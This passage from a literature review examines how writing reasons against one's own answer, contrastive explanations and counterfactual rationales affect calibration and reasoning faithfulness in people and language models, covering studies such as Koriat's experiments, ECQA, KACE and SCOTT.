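The calibration score groups answers by confidence, as the ECE does, but averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Its square root gives a typical gap, which fell from about 15 percentage points to about 7. Koriat and colleagues called the calibration after people filled in the table one of the best they had observed.

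Accuracy rose by 4.0 points and confidence fell by 2.3, so nearly two thirds of the drop in overconfidence came from better answers, although the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant on its own. It is also unclear whether people became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A measure of how much accuracy differed between confidence levels rose from 0.009 to 0.018, but this change was not significant either.

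Everyone did the ordinary questions first, so practice could explain the improvement. Effort could also explain it, since people spent about three minutes on each question in the second set.

### One reason at a time

The second experiment tested these explanations. Two hundred new volunteers each answered 30 ordinary questions, then 30 more with an extra step between choosing an option and stating their confidence. Some wrote the best reason supporting their choice, some the best reason contradicting it, and some one of each.

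| Reason written | People analysed | Overconfidence, ordinary → with reasons | Calibration score, ordinary → with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 66 | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Contradicting | 55 | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 (significant) |
| Both | 68 | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 (not significant) |

Practice is an unlikely explanation, because calibration did not improve steadily within either half of the session. Effort does not explain the result well either, since writing a supporting reason also takes effort and changed almost nothing. Koriat and colleagues think people already have a supporting reason in mind when they judge their confidence, so writing it down adds nothing.

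Contradicting reasons were hard to produce. Of the 66 people asked for them, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and the researchers excluded these 11 from the main analysis. The improvement remained significant when they were included.

The paper concludes that only contradicting reasons improved calibration, but its figures support this only weakly. The calibration score, where lower is better, fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote only contradicting reasons and in the group that wrote both kinds. The drop in the second group missed statistical significance because the measurement was noisier. The tests also compared each group's results with its own results on ordinary questions, not with the other groups' results. The test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.003 for the drop in the contradicting group and 0.006 for the drop in the supporting group. These two drops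 differ by only 0.004, which is well within chance. The experiment gives some evidence that contradicting reasons help, but very little that they help more than other reasons.

Koriat and colleagues accepted the weak result for "both" as real and tried to explain it. When people wrote both reasons, the contradicting one was seldom independent of the supporting one, and often only qualified it or cast doubt on it. The researchers suggest that writing even one supporting reason may be enough to produce the bias, unless people then have to search for every reason on the other side, as participants did in the first experiment.

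People in the first experiment wrote reasons before choosing an answer, while people in the second chose first. To test whether this order mattered, a further group of 44 wrote one reason in favour of each option, then chose, then stated their confidence. Their calibration was no better than on the ordinary questions they answered. This suggests that the order made little difference, though some of them may have silently settled on an answer before writing anything.

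### Arguing against one's own answer

A contradicting reason is a refutation only if the answer it argues against is wrong. If someone thinks the ball costs 10 cents, they can refute that answer by writing that the total would then be $1.20. But someone who correctly answers 5 cents has to argue for 10 cents or find some fault with 5, which is close to writing a counterfactual rationale. People in the second experiment were right about 64% of the time, so most of their contradicting reasons were probably arguments against a right answer.

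People asked for supporting reasons could also give a reason against the option they had rejected. Someone who answered 5 cents and explained why 10 cents is wrong would have been following the instructions for supporting reasons, which did not improve calibration.

The reasons people wrote in the first experiment point the same way. Koriat and colleagues correlated the strength of the first reason of each kind with the person's confidence:

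| Kind of reason | Correlation with confidence |
|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 0.66 |
| Against the rejected answer | 0.39 |
| For the rejected answer | 0.00 |
| Against the chosen answer | −0.02 |

People with a strong reason against the other option were more confident. If models behave similarly, training a model to write refutations of options it has already rejected could make it more confident, whether or not it is right. Refutations seem more likely to reduce overconfidence when they target the answer the model would otherwise give.

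The last two rows are puzzling together, because having to write opposing reasons improved calibration even though those reasons had no relation to confidence. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the requirement makes people less confident in general, but that they still judge which answers to be surest of by the reasons in favour. *Categorical Confidence*, a study of another way to improve people's confidence judgments, suggests that asking for contradicting reasons may simply hint to people that their estimates should change. On either account, people could become less overconfident without getting better at spotting their mistakes.

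Feedback produced similar gains. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 12 people calibration feedback over 11 sessions of 200 questions each. Their average calibration score improved from 0.015 to 0.005, almost entirely after the first round of feedback, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks with different content. Koriat's volunteers had no training. They wrote reasons for the question they were answering, and nobody tested whether they were better calibrated on later questions without writing any.

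### Lawyers predicting their own cases

The technique did not work when researchers tried it on professionals making real predictions. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American litigators to pick a case heading for trial, state the minimum outcome they would count as a win, and estimate their chance of achieving it. Before giving the estimate, 212 of them were asked for reasons they might fail, and the other 269 were not.

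Average confidence was 64.3% in both groups. The lawyers reached their goals in about 57% of cases, and in both groups those who put their chances above 60% were overconfident. Years of experience made no difference to calibration.

This contradicts the 1980 results less than it seems to. The lawyers' estimates varied enough that the study could easily have missed a true difference of 3 points, and the drops in confidence in Koriat's experiments were smaller than that, at 2.3 points in the first and 0.9 points in the contradicting group of the second. The lawyers had also already set their goals, so they could adjust only their confidence. The general-knowledge volunteers could also choose a better answer after thinking about it, which produced most of the gain in the first experiment.

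Lawyers preparing for trial have presumably thought about how the case could go wrong. The reasons the lawyers gave most often were about the facts of the case, such as weak evidence, followed by unpredictable judges and juries. They may have learned nothing new by writing these down. Eighteen of the lawyers asked for reasons gave none, but the researchers still counted them in the reasons group, which would slightly dilute any effect.

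Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues did find one difference. Among lawyers who gave themselves less than a 45% chance of achieving their goals, those who had not been asked for reasons were underconfident, while those who had were well calibrated. But average confidence was almost the same in the two groups, at 26% and 28%, so the difference came from how many achieved their goals. It is hard to see how a survey question could have changed that. With only 65 lawyers in this range, chance is a more likely explanation.

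### Explaining why each option could be true

Two studies, from 1982 and 1992, also had difficulty replicating the original result, according to *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007). The paper proposes that people quickly notice which option feels more familiar, assume it is true, and search their memory for an explanation, paying little attention to the other option. On this account, asking for reasons against the favourite is the wrong remedy, because people don't store knowledge as lists of reasons for and against. Someone who struggles to think of a reason against an answer may even become more confident in it.

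Their remedy was to make people consider each option separately, as if it were the only one. In their first experiment, 184 students answered 30 two-option questions about personal finance. Some stated their confidence in the usual way. Others gave a separate probability, from 0% to 100%, that each option was true. These probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, so the researchers converted them:

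confidence in A = C(A) / [C(A) + C(B)]

C(A) and C(B) are the probabilities the student gave to the two options. A student who gave 90% to "5 cents" and 30% to "10 cents" would have a confidence of 90/120, or 75%, in "5 cents". Students who rated the options separately were less overconfident.

In a second experiment with 141 students, one group also had to assume that each option was true and type an explanation of why, which meant writing a counterfactual rationale for the wrong option. This group was the least overconfident, and on some questions it was underconfident. Students who only rated the options got fewer answers right, which Sieck and colleagues attribute to random error, so part of the explaining group's advantage over them may be luck.

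The experiments also varied how tempting the wrong option was. The researchers paired each right answer with either the most popular wrong answer or the second most popular, based on a survey of 4,024 high school seniors. In the second experiment, the more tempting option made students in the usual format noticeably less accurate (a standardised effect of 0.68) but hardly less confident (0.03). Among students who explained both options, the effect on accuracy was about the same (0.67), but confidence also fell (0.40). Arguing for the tempting answer seems to have made students take it more seriously, without making them any better at avoiding it. The evidence is suggestive, because the difference in confidence between the formats was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second.

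However, these comparisons measured confidence in two different ways. Students in the usual format stated one number between 50% and 100%, while the others gave two numbers that the researchers combined. Combining them can lower the measured confidence even if students feel just as sure. *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2022) raises a similar objection to another technique, which asks people to assign a probability to every possible outcome. Earlier research had found that this technique reduced overconfidence, but had measured confidence differently in the groups it compared.

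Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered experiments in which people predicted the results of football games or the preferences of other participants. Some of them then assigned probabilities to all the possible outcomes, and everyone answered the same questions about their confidence. The researchers expected assigning probabilities to lower confidence, but it usually raised it. In an experiment with 1,277 people, the stated chance of being close to the right answer rose by about 4 percentage points. In another experiment, the researchers checked accuracy and found that it had not risen as much as confidence. Assigning probabilities seems to have reinforced what people already believed.

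Asking for a second and third guess also tended to raise confidence. The only variation that lowered it asked people to tick every range that might contain the answer, and their average rating fell slightly, from 5.45 to 5.23 on a nine-point scale.

These people only had to consider other outcomes, not argue for them, so the results do not directly contradict Sieck and colleagues, but they do show that bringing alternatives to mind is not enough. The 44 people in Koriat's follow-up group wrote a reason for each option and gave a single confidence figure in the usual way, but they did not improve. Separate ratings may therefore matter more than the arguments. The objection about measurement does not apply to the main results from 1980, since everyone in those experiments stated their confidence on the same scale.

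### Rationales and calibration in language models

The closest equivalent of these experiments for a language model would be asking it to argue against its answer before stating its confidence. Unlike training on refutations, this kind of prompting doesn't change the model's parameters.

Zhu and colleagues studied both prompting and training, but with ordinary rationales. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on 18 tasks, with and without rationales written by GPT-3.5. They drew ten answers to each question, took the most common one as the model's answer, and used its share of the ten as the model's confidence. If six of the ten were "5 cents", the confidence was 60%.

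On 12 of the 18 tasks, models trained with rationales had a lower ECE than models trained on answers alone. The table gives the average ECE over the five tasks where calibration improved most.

| Model | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, prompted with examples | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.506 | 0.059 |

Fine-tuning on answers alone badly damaged calibration on these tasks, and including rationales prevented the damage. For the model before fine-tuning, adding rationales to the prompt made much less difference, lowering the ECE on three of the five tasks and raising it on the other two. Zhu and colleagues also report that prompting GPT-3.5 with rationales improved its calibration, even though it did not improve accuracy on every task.

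Most of the improvement from training followed accuracy. Across the 18 tasks, the relation was close to a straight line, with a correlation of 0.97:

improvement in ECE = 0.75 × improvement in accuracy + 0.046

On the mathematics tasks, rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. The line predicts that ECE will fall by about 0.35 when accuracy rises by 40 points, fall by only 0.05 when accuracy does not change, and rise by 0.03 when accuracy drops by 10 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to task difficulty, since rationales improved both accuracy and calibration more on harder tasks. Much of the pattern probably arises because higher accuracy by itself lowers an overconfident model's ECE.

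Measuring confidence by agreement among ten samples may also have favoured rationales. A model trained on answers alone produces only a few tokens, so its samples can easily agree on the same wrong answer. A model that reasons first can make a different mistake in each sample, which leads to different answers and lowers its measured confidence. This measure is useful to someone willing to draw ten samples, but it does not show that the model would state a sensible confidence in a single reply.

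The researchers kept only rationales that led to the right answer, so their training data contained no refutations of answers marked as wrong. Neither they nor the psychologists trained people or models on refutations and then measured calibration, so their results cannot show whether such training helps. The results do suggest that a test should compare a refutation-trained model with one trained on rationales for the right answer, since training on those rationales alone can greatly change ECE. Both models should state their confidence in the same way, on questions that come without refutations, and whoever runs the test should report accuracy and AUROC as well as ECE.

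## Explanations that compare the options of a question

To compare training on refutations with training on rationales for the right answer, researchers need data that contain both. They began building such data for multiple-choice questions around 2021. Several took the idea from philosophy, where a *contrastive explanation* is an account of why one thing holds rather than a named alternative.

### Why 5 cents rather than 10

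*Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021) draws on work by the philosopher Peter Lipton and the computer scientist Tim Miller. In their account, people who ask "Why P?" usually mean "Why P rather than Q?". P is the *fact* and Q, which the speaker may leave unsaid, is the *foil*. A good answer points to a difference between the two. Miller argues that such an answer is also easier to produce, because it can leave out every cause the fact and foil share.

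A full explanation of why the ball costs 5 cents has to derive the price from everything in the question. An explanation of why it costs 5 cents rather than 10 only has to point out that a 10-cent ball and a $1.00 bat differ by 90 cents, not the required $1.00. If the alternative is 40 dollars, the explanation only has to mention that the two items together cost $1.10. Each wrong answer conflicts with a different part of the question. Neither explanation rules out 6 cents, so comparing options establishes the answer only when the comparisons cover every option and one of the options is right.

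People seem to explain choices by comparing the options. Paranjape and colleagues asked ten people to answer 100 commonsense questions and explain their reasoning, without telling them what an explanation should look like. On one test, 76% of the explanations explicitly compared the two options, and on another, 64% did. Each question on both tests has only two options, which often differ by a word or a short phrase, and this probably makes people more likely to compare them.

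### ECQA: a statement for or against each option

CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday questions with five options each. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected human explanations for it, called CoS-E, and reported that a model trained to generate such explanations improved the best result on the test by 10%. The CoS-E explanations covered only the right option, and many were poor. In 2021 Aggarwal and colleagues published ECQA, which covers about 11,000 of the questions. For each question, people wrote statements supporting the right option and statements against each wrong one, then combined them into a short text.

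One question is "A cat can't talk, but a cat can what?" The right option is "meow", and the others are "see king", "shed fur", "sleep all day" and "live many years". *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) reproduces the ECQA text, which says that a cat "can meow but cannot see the king". It adds that cats communicate by meowing and not by sleeping, shedding or living long. The first part gives no reason and is false, since a cat can see a king. The second part draws a real contrast, because cats also sleep, shed and live long, but only meowing resembles talking.

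Some CommonsenseQA questions also have several acceptable answers, as the same paper notes, partly because the people who wrote the wrong options tried to make them hard to reject. An annotator who has to refute an acceptable answer can only deny it or make something up.

Aggarwal and colleagues trained models to write these explanations and scored how closely the output resembled the human versions. The separate statements scored 36.4 out of 100 and the combined texts scored 61.9. These scores do not measure whether the explanations helped a model answer questions.

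Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) tested that in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*. They fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model, to choose an option after reading the question and, for some of the training questions, a rationale. In this arrangement, the model only reads the refutation. They used CoS-E for some models and ECQA for others, and tested each model with and without rationales.

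| Rationales in training | Share of training questions that had one | Accuracy without rationales at test | Accuracy with the same kind of rationale at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.0% | – |
| CoS-E | 5% | 53.8% | 72.5% |
| ECQA | 5% | 54.1% | 86.4% |
| CoS-E | 100% | 48.2% | 78.5% |
| ECQA | 100% | 38.1% | 96.6% |

Rationales helped a lot when the model could read them at test time. On questions without them, every model trained with rationales did worse than the one trained on answers alone. When 5% of the training questions had rationales, it made almost no difference whether those rationales refuted the wrong options. When all the training questions had rationales, the ECQA model did much worse, presumably because it had learned to find the answer in the rationale and had never practised without one.

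ECQA explanations make the answer easy to find. Sun and colleagues gave people 100 explanations without the questions and asked them to pick the right option. People picked correctly for 78% of the ECQA explanations and 43% of the CoS-E ones. An explanation that rejects four of five options reveals that the fifth is correct, even if all its reasons are bad.

The order of the sentences also reveals the right option, because ECQA texts always discuss it first. The figures in the table come from texts whose sentences the researchers had shuffled. A model trained on 5% of the texts, with their sentences in the original order, scored 93.9% on test texts in the original order and 76.7% on shuffled ones.

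The paper's headline result is a 57% improvement from adding ECQA rationales to 5% of the training data. This figure needs careful interpretation because it is a relative increase, from 55.0% to 86.4%, and the model that scored 55.0% was given rationales at test time without having been trained on any.

In practice, new questions don't come with human explanations, so the model would have to write its own. Sun and colleagues trained one T5 model to write ECQA-style rationales and others to answer after reading them. Accuracy was about 45%, well below the 57% that the same kind of model achieved by answering directly. The model writing the rationales was small, so its refutations may have been too poor to help.

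ECQA and CoS-E also differ in much more than refutations. ECQA's explanations are longer and better written, and in a comparison of 120 questions, people found useful background knowledge in 86% of them, against 30% of CoS-E's. The ECQA models did no better on questions without rationales, so in this experiment neither the refutations nor the better writing produced a benefit that carried over.

### Templates for comparing two options

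Paranjape and colleagues had a model produce the comparisons without training it on human explanations. They asked people to explain their choices on 250 questions and turned the phrasings that came up at least ten times into templates, such as "P are __ while Q are __". In one question, someone with a bag of peanuts and raisins wants the sweeter snack. The template becomes "Peanuts are __ while raisins are __", and a language model fills the gaps to give "peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet".

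A second model, GPT-2 XL, then chooses the answer. For each option a and each completed template e, it computes a score:

score(a, e) = (1/k) × log P(question with a filled in, followed by e)

P is the probability the model gives to the whole text, and k is the text's length. Dividing by k stops longer texts from losing just because of their length. Adding up the results over all the completed templates gives a total for each option, and the model picks the option with the higher total. The researchers tested GPT-2 XL before and after fine-tuning it to choose the right option given the comparisons.

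They compared this with giving GPT-2 XL no explanation, and with an earlier method called self-talk, in which a model generates general questions, such as "What is the definition of...", and answers them. They also swapped the two options in every comparison, giving text such as "raisins are salty while peanuts are sweet". This should lower the model's accuracy if it relies on the comparison. For the results in the table, the templates were filled in by T5-Large, a smaller model than the one self-talk used. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two things fits a gap in a sentence, and in PIQA it chooses which of two methods achieves a practical goal.

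| Test | No explanation | Self-talk | Comparison | Comparison with options swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, before fine-tuning | 54.8% | 55.1% | 59.2% | 56.2% |
| Winogrande, after fine-tuning | 77.9% | 78.4% | 79.1% | 75.3% |
| PIQA, before fine-tuning | 62.6% | 69.5% | 72.5% | 68.1% |
| PIQA, after fine-tuning | 80.1% | 82.3% | 83.5% | 80.2% |

Comparisons beat self-talk in every row, but by only about one percentage point after fine-tuning. The paper does not test a template that describes the right option alone, such as "Raisins are __", so its results don't show how much of the gain comes from comparing the options and how much comes from just asking about them, which self-talk often fails to do.

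Swapping the options lowered accuracy by 3 to 4.4 points. After fine-tuning, this drop eliminated the benefit of the comparisons, so the benefit depended on which option had which property. Before fine-tuning, however, swapped comparisons on PIQA still beat no explanation by 5.5 points, more than half of the original gain. Some of that gain must have come from something other than assigning each property to the correct option, perhaps from extra text about relevant objects.

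The drops are also small for a model that supposedly bases its answers on the comparisons. People who read a sample of swapped comparisons and assumed they were true judged that the swap favoured the other option in 67% of cases on Winogrande and 59% on PIQA. A model that mostly followed the text would have changed far more of its answers. The swap tests faithfulness like the planted mistakes in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, and the result suggests that GPT-2 XL reached most of its answers without the comparisons.

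People also rated the explanations:

| Share of explanations rated | Self-talk, Winogrande | Comparison, Winogrande | Self-talk, PIQA | Comparison, PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 70.4% | 73.1% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Factually correct | 40.8% | 43.0% | 38.8% | 39.4% |
| Helpful | 22.5% | 42.8% | 27.7% | 32.8% |

The paper describes the comparisons as "overwhelmingly preferred", but this is true only of the helpfulness ratings on Winogrande. Fewer than half of the comparisons were factually correct, even though the sample came only from questions that the model got right with a comparison and wrong without one.

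Comparing options in pairs becomes cumbersome as the number of options grows, since five options already make ten pairs. When Paranjape and colleagues tried this on CommonsenseQA and chose answers by a vote across the pairs, accuracy rose only from 37.2% without explanations to 38.1%.

### KACE: why this label and not another

*KACE* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). Like earlier systems, KACE generates explanations of why the chosen label is right, but it also generates explanations of why the other labels are wrong.

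First, one model marks the key phrases in the two sentences. The system then replaces some of them with broader or narrower terms until a classifier gives the altered pair a different label. Finally, two versions of GPT-2 receive the original pair, the altered pair and related facts from a dictionary and a database of general knowledge. One explains why the label is right, and the other, fine-tuned on human examples, explains why another label is wrong.

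In the paper's main example, the first sentence describes a woman and a child making clay sculptures, and the second describes a man and a woman painting on canvas. The label is "contradiction". KACE's explanation for this label is reasonable: making sculptures differs from painting. Its explanation for why the label is not "neutral" is that making sculptures out of clay is a type of art, which is true but is not a reason to reject "neutral". The altered pair used for this explanation also looks mislabelled. Its second sentence describes a child and a woman making something, which follows from the first, yet KACE treats the pair as neutral.

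Two annotators rated the quality of explanations for 100 sentence pairs. KACE scored 90.5%, while LIREx and NILE, two systems that explain only the chosen label, scored 88.5% and 81.5%.

Chen and colleagues then gave the explanations to classifiers as extra input. BERT-large, a standard language model of the time, scored 91.1% without explanations and 91.9% with those from KACE. NILE had reached 91.5%. The test has about 10,000 sentence pairs, so the 0.4-point lead over NILE amounts to about 40 pairs and could easily be due to chance.

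KACE also had outside knowledge that NILE lacked. Without it, KACE's accuracy fell to 91.3%, slightly below NILE's. KACE's advantage over explaining only the right label therefore seems to come from that knowledge, and the refutations may have contributed nothing.

### Rejecting an option can be harder than choosing one

The weak refutations in these datasets raise the question of whether models are worse at rejecting wrong answers than at finding right ones. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023) tested this on two-option commonsense and science questions by asking models to reason step by step towards either the right option or the wrong one. The two tasks are logically equivalent because each question has one right and one wrong option. But GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon were always less accurate when they had to find the wrong option. Answers from the two approaches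 also agreed less often than repeated answers from either one.

Part of the difficulty may come from the unusual instruction, because models are trained on far more text that argues for right answers. A model can also interpret a question correctly but then fail to follow the instruction to name the wrong option.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2023) tested whether models recognise why each option is right or wrong. They asked people to explain each option in 943 reading questions that require logical reasoning, then used the explanations to make 3,003 multiple-choice questions about the reasons. Models often failed these questions even when they had answered the original one correctly, and they did especially badly on reasons for rejecting wrong options. A right answer is therefore poor evidence that a model knows why the other options are wrong.

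The ability to write comparisons also depends on the model. Ranaldi, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Eliciting Critical Reasoning in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models via Contrastive Explanations*, asked models to answer questions using five passages from a search system, and to explain which passages were relevant and which were not. This instruction raised GPT-4o's accuracy on all four tests and lowered Llama-2-7B's on all four. On questions that people typed into Google, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 49.4%, while Llama-2-7B's fell from 27.8% to 24.6%.

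Newer models have long overtaken those that Balepur and colleagues and Kawabata and Sugawara tested, and the best may well answer these particular questions easily. But newer models still sometimes reject right options for false reasons. *From Knowledge to Inference* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes failures on a question about which of four countries had reported all four measures of tobacco use. The correct answer is Brazil. GLM-4.7 chose Chile, with the argument that Brazil often lacks data on smokeless tobacco. Kimi K2 Thinking produced an argument for Canada but then gave the letter for Argentina. The researchers selected these examples because the models failed, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

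### Training sets with a reason against every option

The tobacco question comes from GlobalHealthAtlas, a collection of 280,210 public-health questions that Yan and colleagues generated with language models, mostly from World Health Organization documents. About half are multiple-choice questions with four options. For these, they instructed the model that writes the final reasoning to explain why the right option is right and each of the other three is wrong.

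For example, one question asks how tuberculosis mainly spreads, and the right option is airborne droplets. The reasoning rules out contaminated water because it spreads diseases such as cholera, and mosquito bites because they spread diseases such as malaria. These reasons link each wrong option to diseases it does spread, which could help with other questions. The reasoning rules out sexual contact because tuberculosis is not a sexually transmitted infection, which only repeats that the option is wrong.

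It is unclear how many of the refutations are sound. The model that writes the final version receives the question, the answer and an earlier draft of the reasoning, but not the source document. If the draft skips an option, the model has to supply a reason from its own knowledge. An automatic filter then scores the question, the options and the answer against the source, but its instructions do not include the reasoning.

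Requiring a reason against every option could also teach a model to invent reasons. On the tobacco question, a model fine-tuned on this data chose Canada and stated that Argentina and Brazil had each reported three of the measures and Chile two. The claim about Brazil is false, and nothing in the question supports any of these counts. The dataset's reference reasoning for this question has the same form, stating which measures each country reported. If the training examples include reasoning like this, a model that doesn't know the figures could learn to make confident claims in the right format, which would make its explanations less faithful and more persuasive.

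Fine-tuning on GlobalHealthAtlas raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 85.4% to 87.3% on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error. With noise added to the questions, the model scored 77.3% both before and after fine-tuning. The researchers also report gains for most models on a ten-point quality scale, but these scores depend partly on how closely the reasoning and terminology resemble the training data.

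Yan and colleagues compare each trained model with the same model before training. They do not train a second model on the same questions with explanations of only the right option, so any gain could come from the public-health facts, the worked reasoning or the refutations.

Ranaldi and colleagues came closer to such a comparison, although their explanations reject passages rather than answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2 models on 2,000 explanations written by GPT-4, then repeated the training without the step that discusses which passages are relevant and which are not. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 42.6% to 33.2% on the Google questions and from 70.3% to 60.6% on a trivia test.

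The drop may not come from losing the contrast alone, because the missing step also explains why the useful passages are useful, and removing it may have left explanations that no longer made sense. Keeping all the steps but putting them in random order lowered accuracy on the trivia test almost as much, to 61.0%. On the Google questions, the larger model trained without the step did worse than a 7-billion-parameter model trained with no explanations, which scored 36.8%.

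ECQA would allow a cleaner experiment because its annotators wrote the statements supporting the right option separately from those against the wrong ones. Researchers could train one model to write only the supporting statements before its answer and another to write both kinds, with the lengths matched as described earlier.

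## Distilling reasoning that the student's answer must follow

A model could correctly explain why 10 cents is wrong and still answer the bat-and-ball question from memory. Several groups have therefore trained models so that the answer depends on the written reasoning, or so that the model explains what determined its answer. Some of them use wrong answers in this training, but without explaining why those answers are wrong.

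### How much answers depend on reasoning

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models mention a hint in the question when they use it. Models trained to reason at length before answering mentioned the hint more often than other models, but still often omitted it.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, measured how much the answers of three small open models depended on their reasoning. They replaced each model's reasoning with dots and checked whether its answer changed. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, this changed only 4.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. Llama got 92% of the questions right, so it presumably knew most of the answers without reasoning. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require combining several facts, the dots changed 71% of its answers.

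Different tests can give very different results for the same model. The dots changed 54% of Qwen3-8B's answers on ARC-Easy. But when the researchers cut off its reasoning at successive sentences, its answer differed from the final one only about 2% of the time on average. Perhaps the first sentence was enough to determine the answer, or the dots disrupted the model.

Llama changed 96% of its ARC-Easy answers when its reasoning was replaced with an argument for a different answer. So a model may follow almost any argument it is given, even if it doesn't need its own reasoning to reach its answer. Most of the training methods below aim to make the model either follow the reasoning it is given or depend more on its own, and improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

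### Contrastive decoding

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked on *distillation*, in which a small student model learns from text written by a larger teacher. They read 100 rationales written by GPT-3 and found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. A student trained on such rationales could learn that the text before an answer has little to do with the answer.

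The teacher in SCOTT was GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. It received a question with its right answer and wrote a rationale for that answer. A model writing in the ordinary way often picks the most probable token at each step. With *contrastive decoding*, the teacher also computes how probable each token would be if it had received a wrong answer instead, and favours tokens that fit only the right one. For each candidate token t, it computes:

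G(t) = log [ P(t | question, right answer, text so far) / P(t | question, wrong answer, text so far) ]

It then picks the token with the highest value of P(t | question, right answer, text so far) + G(t).

Suppose the teacher is explaining why the ball costs 5 cents and has written "The bat costs". With invented probabilities, and treating each price as one token, the scores might be:

| Next token | Probability given "5 cents" | Probability given "10 cents" | G | Score |
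|---|---|---|---|---|
| "more" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| "$1.05" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 | 2.09 |
| "$1.10" | 0.02 | 0.25 | −2.53 | −2.51 |

Ordinary decoding would pick "more", which is equally likely with either answer, whereas contrastive decoding picks "$1.05", which implies that the answer is 5 cents. The wrong answer influences the choice of words but doesn't have to appear in the rationale.

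The formula adds a probability, which is at most 1, to a logarithm that can be much larger, so a token that hardly fits the sentence can still score highly. For example, a token with a probability of 0.001 given the right answer and 0.00001 given the wrong one would score 4.6 and beat "$1.05". This seems to have done little harm in practice, since annotators judged 97% of the contrastive rationales grammatical, compared with 99% of the ordinary ones.

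The same annotators judged that 48% of the ordinary rationales for StrategyQA supported the answer, compared with 58% of those written by contrast with an empty answer and 63% of those written by contrast with a wrong answer. The annotators agreed with each other only modestly, so the difference between 58% and 63% is weak evidence that a wrong answer works better than an empty one.

Some of the preferred rationales were still poor. One question asks whether a dozen pickles are good for easing hypertension, and the right answer is no. The rationale written by contrast with "yes" gives the recommended daily intake of sodium as 2,400 mg and the sodium in a dozen pickles as 0.5 g. That is only about a fifth of the daily amount, so it is weak support for the answer.

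### Training the student on wrong rationales

Even with better rationales, a student that can predict the answer from the question alone can learn to write the rationale without using it to answer. SCOTT therefore also trains the student on counterfactual rationales, which the teacher writes to support a randomly chosen wrong answer. When the student is given one of these rationales, it has to give the wrong answer that the rationale supports.

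For a question q with right answer a and rationale r, and a wrong answer a′ with rationale r′, the loss is:

L = −log p(r, a | q) − log p(a′ | q, r′)

The first term trains the student to write both the rationale and the answer. In the second, the loss covers only the answer, so the student isn't trained to write arguments for wrong answers. In the bat-and-ball example, the student would read that taking $1.00 from $1.10 leaves 10 cents, and training would raise the probability of "10 cents" after that text. The same question now leads to different answers depending on the rationale.

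To avoid confusing the student, the researchers put the keyword "[Factual]" or "[Counterfactual]" at the start of both the question and the student's output. On yes/no questions, the student could then learn to give the opposite of its usual answer whenever it sees "[Counterfactual]", without using the rationale. This would not work on questions with five or eight options, because the student would need the rationale to know which wrong option to choose.

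### What SCOTT achieved

The researchers used four sets of questions: CommonsenseQA (five options), QASC (eight options), StrategyQA (yes or no) and CREAK (true or false). The main student was a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters.

They measured faithfulness with a second model, called a simulator, which tries to predict the student's answer. The score is the simulator's accuracy when it reads the question and the rationale, minus its accuracy when it reads only the question. If the simulator predicts 60% of the student's answers from the questions alone and 85% from the questions and rationales together, the score is 25 points.

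Students trained on contrastive rationales generally scored higher than those trained on ordinary or human-written ones, and adding the counterfactual rationales raised the scores further. But the measure has a serious weakness, because many of the rationales end by restating the answer, as in "Thus, someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries." A simulator can copy the answer from such a sentence even if the student used none of the reasoning before it.

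Two further tests altered the rationale. In the first, the researchers replaced half of its tokens at random and measured how much the student's accuracy fell. The student trained on human rationales lost only 1.1 percentage points on CommonsenseQA, so its answers depended little on its reasoning. Students trained on contrastive rationales lost more, and those also trained on counterfactual rationales lost the most. In the second test, the researchers supplied better rationales, and the students trained on both contrastive and counterfactual rationales gained the most. Both patterns also appeared on CREAK, where the answers are only true or false, so the students there had apparently not relied entirely on the loophole.

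The loss in accuracy was small. All the distilled students performed about equally well, except that the one trained on human rationales did slightly better. *SCOTT* attributes that student's advantage to shortcuts from question to answer, which a student can use if it ignores its rationale.

Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, probably because they could answer more questions without help. Newer work does not show a consistent effect of size. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of post-training. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) found that larger models' behaviour was no easier for a reader to predict. These studies measured different things, so their results could all be correct.

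### Following a wrong argument is not refuting it

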